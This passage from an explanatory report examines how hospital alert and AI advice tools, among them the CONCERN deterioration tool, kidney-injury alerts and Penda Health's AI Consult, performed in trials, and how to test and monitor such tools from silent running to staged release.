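| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that the event happened at a lower rate with CONCERN. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173, a reduction of about 9%, although the paper reports 11.2%.

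The death rate was lower, but the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it didn't count deaths in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. The tool increased these transfers, so it could have reduced the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone.

A rough calculation suggests that the additional transfers explain less than half of the difference. At the usual-care rate, the units with CONCERN would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than they actually had. They also had about 58 more transfers than the usual-care rate would predict. Even if all 58 patients later died, there would still be about 75 fewer deaths than expected. This calculation ignores differences between the groups, such as the number of intensive care units (12 in usual care and nine with CONCERN).

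In a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from wards using CONCERN were less likely to die in hospital. However, if the tool led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill, mortality among transferred patients would fall even if none of them benefited.

As the simulation suggested, nurses watched patients more closely and involved doctors sooner. The simulation could not have predicted the effect on deaths, or whether intensive care had room for the additional patients, though a computer model of bed capacity could have helped with the latter.

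### Kidney alerts and an unexplained rise in deaths

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a much simpler warning at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients, and staff often fail to record it. When a patient's blood test met the definition, a pop-up alerted anyone who was authorized to order treatment and offered a set of low-risk tests.

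The researchers had already tested kidney alerts in a trial at another hospital, where 7.7% of patients with alerts died, compared with 7.1% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before the new trial, they taught staff how the alert worked but did not recommend particular treatments. The ethics boards classed the trial as minimal risk and did not require patients' consent.

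The system randomly assigned 6,030 patients to alerts or usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury. The alerts changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of the alert group received an order for an intravenous fluid drip within a day, compared with 34.8% of the usual-care group.

The overall death rate was also the same in both groups, but this concealed a large difference between hospitals.

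| | Deaths, usual care | Deaths, with alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 232 (9.0%) | 213 (7.9%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 33 (8.6%) | 59 (15.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| All six hospitals | 265 (8.9%) | 272 (8.9%) | Not significantly different |

The higher death rate at the non-teaching hospitals could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the two non-teaching hospitals had just 765 patients between them. However, the death rate there with usual care matched the rate two years before the trial, so the comparison group was not unusually healthy. Adjusting for patients' characteristics lowered the relative risk of death, but it was still 1.58. Harm seems more likely than not, though Wilson and colleagues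 rightly say that it is premature to blame the lack of teaching services.

The researchers looked for a cause of the deaths, but extra fluid, drugs, the type of clinician who received the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain them. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson as saying, "We don't have one clear culprit". The alerts may have distracted staff from more important work, or made them feel they had to act even when treatment was unnecessary.

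A simulation could have tested the first of these ideas. The simulated patient would have a mild kidney injury and a more urgent problem, such as a bleeding ulcer, and testers would measure how long the urgent treatment took with and without the alert. They would need to repeat the alert for each clinician, because in the trial a typical patient's record reached seven clinicians, each of whom could receive it separately.

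But a simulation would probably not have predicted the deaths. Nobody knew which behaviour to look for, and the same alert seemed harmless at the teaching hospitals, where testers might well have run the simulation.

The two trials don't show that a quiet icon is better than a pop-up, because the tools differed in too many other ways. CONCERN reached nurses as well as doctors and covered many kinds of deterioration, while the kidney alert excluded nurses and pharmacists and addressed a condition without a proven general treatment.

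An alert can correctly identify high-risk patients without improving their outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients. Patients who triggered alerts were at high risk, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. The review also describes a before-and-after study of a new alert system in which one ward had fewer deaths and another showed no difference. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, treats surveillance as a process that includes the clinical response, rather than as a diagnostic test. A scenario that ends when the warning appears omits that response, the step that failed in Bailey's trial.

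### Red alerts at Penda's clinics

Penda Health's use of AI Consult shows what clinicians do with advice when nobody is standing beside them. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask a language model for feedback. Penda then audited 100 randomly chosen visits, comparing the advice with the clinician's notes from before and after it.

According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the auditors rated 85 of the answers good or outstanding and 14 neutral, while one visit had too little information to judge. None of the advice was harmful, but with 99 answers rated, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%. The more immediate problem was that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice they could have acted on.

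Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically, with the traffic-light warnings described earlier. Clinicians can leave a yellow warning unopened. They have to acknowledge a red one before continuing, but they don't have to change the treatment.

Testing before launch exposed two problems with timing. Penda first considered checking a visit only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In a later design, acknowledging one red warning could trigger a new check of a section the clinician was still writing, which produced another red warning. The engineers changed the rules to stop this cycle.

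The tool also gave too many red warnings when clinicians left details out of a patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold for these warnings but kept red warnings for missing vital signs. Staff kept adjusting the tool during an initial period of live use.

For the main study, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed visit notes for errors.

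| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with the tool for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's initial response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. The researchers see this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the problems before the tool pointed them out. That is plausible, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red response. For example, they might record a symptom check more often without doing it more often. Penda could test this by sending actors to the clinics as patients and comparing what clinicians asked with what they recorded.

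The tool was still giving red warnings in 35% of visits. Penda also needs to track how many red warnings remain at the end of a visit, counting correct and incorrect ones separately. Clinicians can ignore a larger share of warnings even as fewer visits trigger one. If red warnings start in 35% of visits and clinicians resolve half of them, 17.5% of visits still end with a warning.

The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the measured improvement may be better record-keeping. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later randomised trial of AI Consult also found no significant improvement in short-term outcomes. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

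GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also reviewed the study's visits. Its reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews. Developers who rely only on a language model to judge a tool may therefore overestimate its benefit.

Better scenarios might have included a clinician who had already told the patient the plan, since that turned out to affect whether advice was useful. Simulating months of busy clinics or the effect of encouragement from managers would have been much harder.

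### Alerts that silently stop working

A tool that passed its tests can fail later when something around it changes. During the kidney trial, an upgrade to the record system stopped the alerts for two weeks, and Wilson and colleagues excluded patients enrolled in that period. In routine use, a hospital might not notice such a failure, because a doctor who sees no alert can't tell whether the system failed or the patient didn't need one.

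The simplest check is to count alerts. If an alert normally appears λ times a day, and its appearances are independent, the chance of seeing none in t days is

e^(−λt)

If an alert normally appears 20 times a day, a whole day without one almost certainly means a fault. For an alert that appears twice a month, staff would have to wait about six weeks before the probability of a gap that long occurring by chance fell below 5%, which is far too long if the alert prevents fatal overdoses.

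Counting recommendations also misses faults that change the advice without stopping it. Suppose the antibiotic dosing tool is set up to receive kidney test results in micromoles per litre, but after an update the laboratory sends them in milligrams per decilitre. A result of 442 in the old unit, which indicates severe kidney failure, arrives as 5. The tool processes this as a sign of excellent kidney function and recommends a full dose. It still makes as many recommendations as before, so the count looks normal.

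A fictitious patient with kidney failure would expose the fault if the lab result came through the laboratory's system, but not if someone typed it directly into the tool, because that would bypass the broken connection. The hospital could run this test every night and after every update, and treat any full dose recommended for this patient as an emergency.

During the trial, software automatically checked CONCERN's inputs and emailed the team if data were missing or if their volume differed from past volumes (Rossetti, 2025, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). The team also received an alert when the tool failed to produce its hourly scores. This happened a few times because of a fault in a web service, and the team restarted the predictions manually. Checks on data volume would not necessarily catch a change in units of measurement, so a hospital should monitor typical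 values too.

A test can also become outdated when people change how they work in response to the tool. CONCERN relies on how nurses record their work, and they may record it differently once they know software is using it. For this reason, the researchers originally allowed for a new version every three months. But they checked the model at the first hospital group before launching it at the second, decided it needed no update, and used the same version throughout.

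Scores on the Leapfrog test suggest that individual safeguards can get worse while the overall result improves. Among hospitals using the Medi-Span drug database, the average overall score rose between 2018 and 2019, but Co and colleagues found that the score for drug interactions fell from 78.0% to 72.3%. The hospitals taking part may have changed, so the drop does not prove that any one of them lost warnings, but staff still need to look at the score for each category.

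Repeating a test is most useful when someone fixes the faults it finds. The Leapfrog Group (2010) reported on 214 hospitals that took its test between June 2008 and January 2010. Nearly all the hospitals that adjusted their systems and then retook the test improved.

### From silent running to full use

A hospital can make a launch less risky by introducing one uncertainty at a time, first real data and then clinicians' reactions.

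| Step | What it can reveal that simulation can't | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How the tool handles real, incomplete records | How clinicians react |
| Small supervised group | Whether advice fits into real work, and how clinicians work around it | Rare harm, and behaviour without supervision |
| Staged release | Fatigue, differences between hospitals and effects on patients | Faults introduced by later updates |
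| Repeated test cases in the live system | Safeguards lost after an update | Whether clinicians act on the warnings |

**Silent running** shows whether real data arrive in time, and it can continue after launch. In the kidney trial, the software recorded silent alerts for patients in the usual-care group, so the researchers could see who opened those patients' records and how often. For the dosing tool, a hospital could compare real prescriptions with the doses the tool would have recommended and ask a pharmacist to examine the largest differences.

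Silent running can't show whether people will come to depend on the tool. It also couldn't show whether nurses would change their record-keeping in response to CONCERN, because they would not see the icon.

Starting with a small supervised group lets the hospital observe how people react while somebody can still step in. In the AMIE clinic study, for example, a physician watched every conversation and could interrupt. Supervisors should look for workarounds as well as errors. If a dosing tool requires the patient's weight, a hurried doctor might enter 70 kg for everyone. A simulated patient's record usually includes a weight, so the doctor has no reason to invent one. In live use, an unusual number of patients weighing exactly 70 kg would reveal the workaround.

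A small pilot is a poor way to detect an effect on deaths. In a pilot of 100 patients like those at the two non-teaching hospitals, with alerts for half of them, there would typically have been about eight deaths with alerts and four without. Chance could easily produce that difference, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 340 patients in each group.

**Staged release** provides those larger numbers. The hospital introduces the tool in a few units at a time and compares them with units still waiting. The order should preferably be random, because starting with the most enthusiastic wards would make the comparison less fair. Wilson and colleagues cite a British trial of this kind that covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. After hospitals introduced kidney alerts and related measures, patients went home sooner, but the death rate did not change.

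A before-and-after comparison is easier but less reliable. In another cited study, mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced decision support for kidney injury. Some of that fall could have come from other improvements in care over the same period.

The people monitoring a staged release should look at each hospital separately. In the kidney trial, the safety board's interim analyses combined all six hospitals, so the opposite trends could have cancelled out. A hospital with few patients will sometimes look dangerous by chance, so the board should decide beforehand what difference would lead it to pause and investigate.

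The release should also be slow enough to show whether the tool's effect fades, as it did in the Philadelphia trial. For the dosing tool, the hospital could plot the weekly share of correct warnings that doctors act on and their response times. If doctors spend 20 seconds on each warning at first but later dismiss most of them in two seconds, they may have stopped reading them.

Clinicians may become less careful once the observers have gone, and logs alone can't show whether they were right to dismiss a warning. A practical method, suggested by Penda's audit, is to choose visits at random each month and compare the notes written before the advice, the advice itself, and the notes written after it. Reviewers should include visits with no warning, because otherwise they won't find the patients the tool missed.
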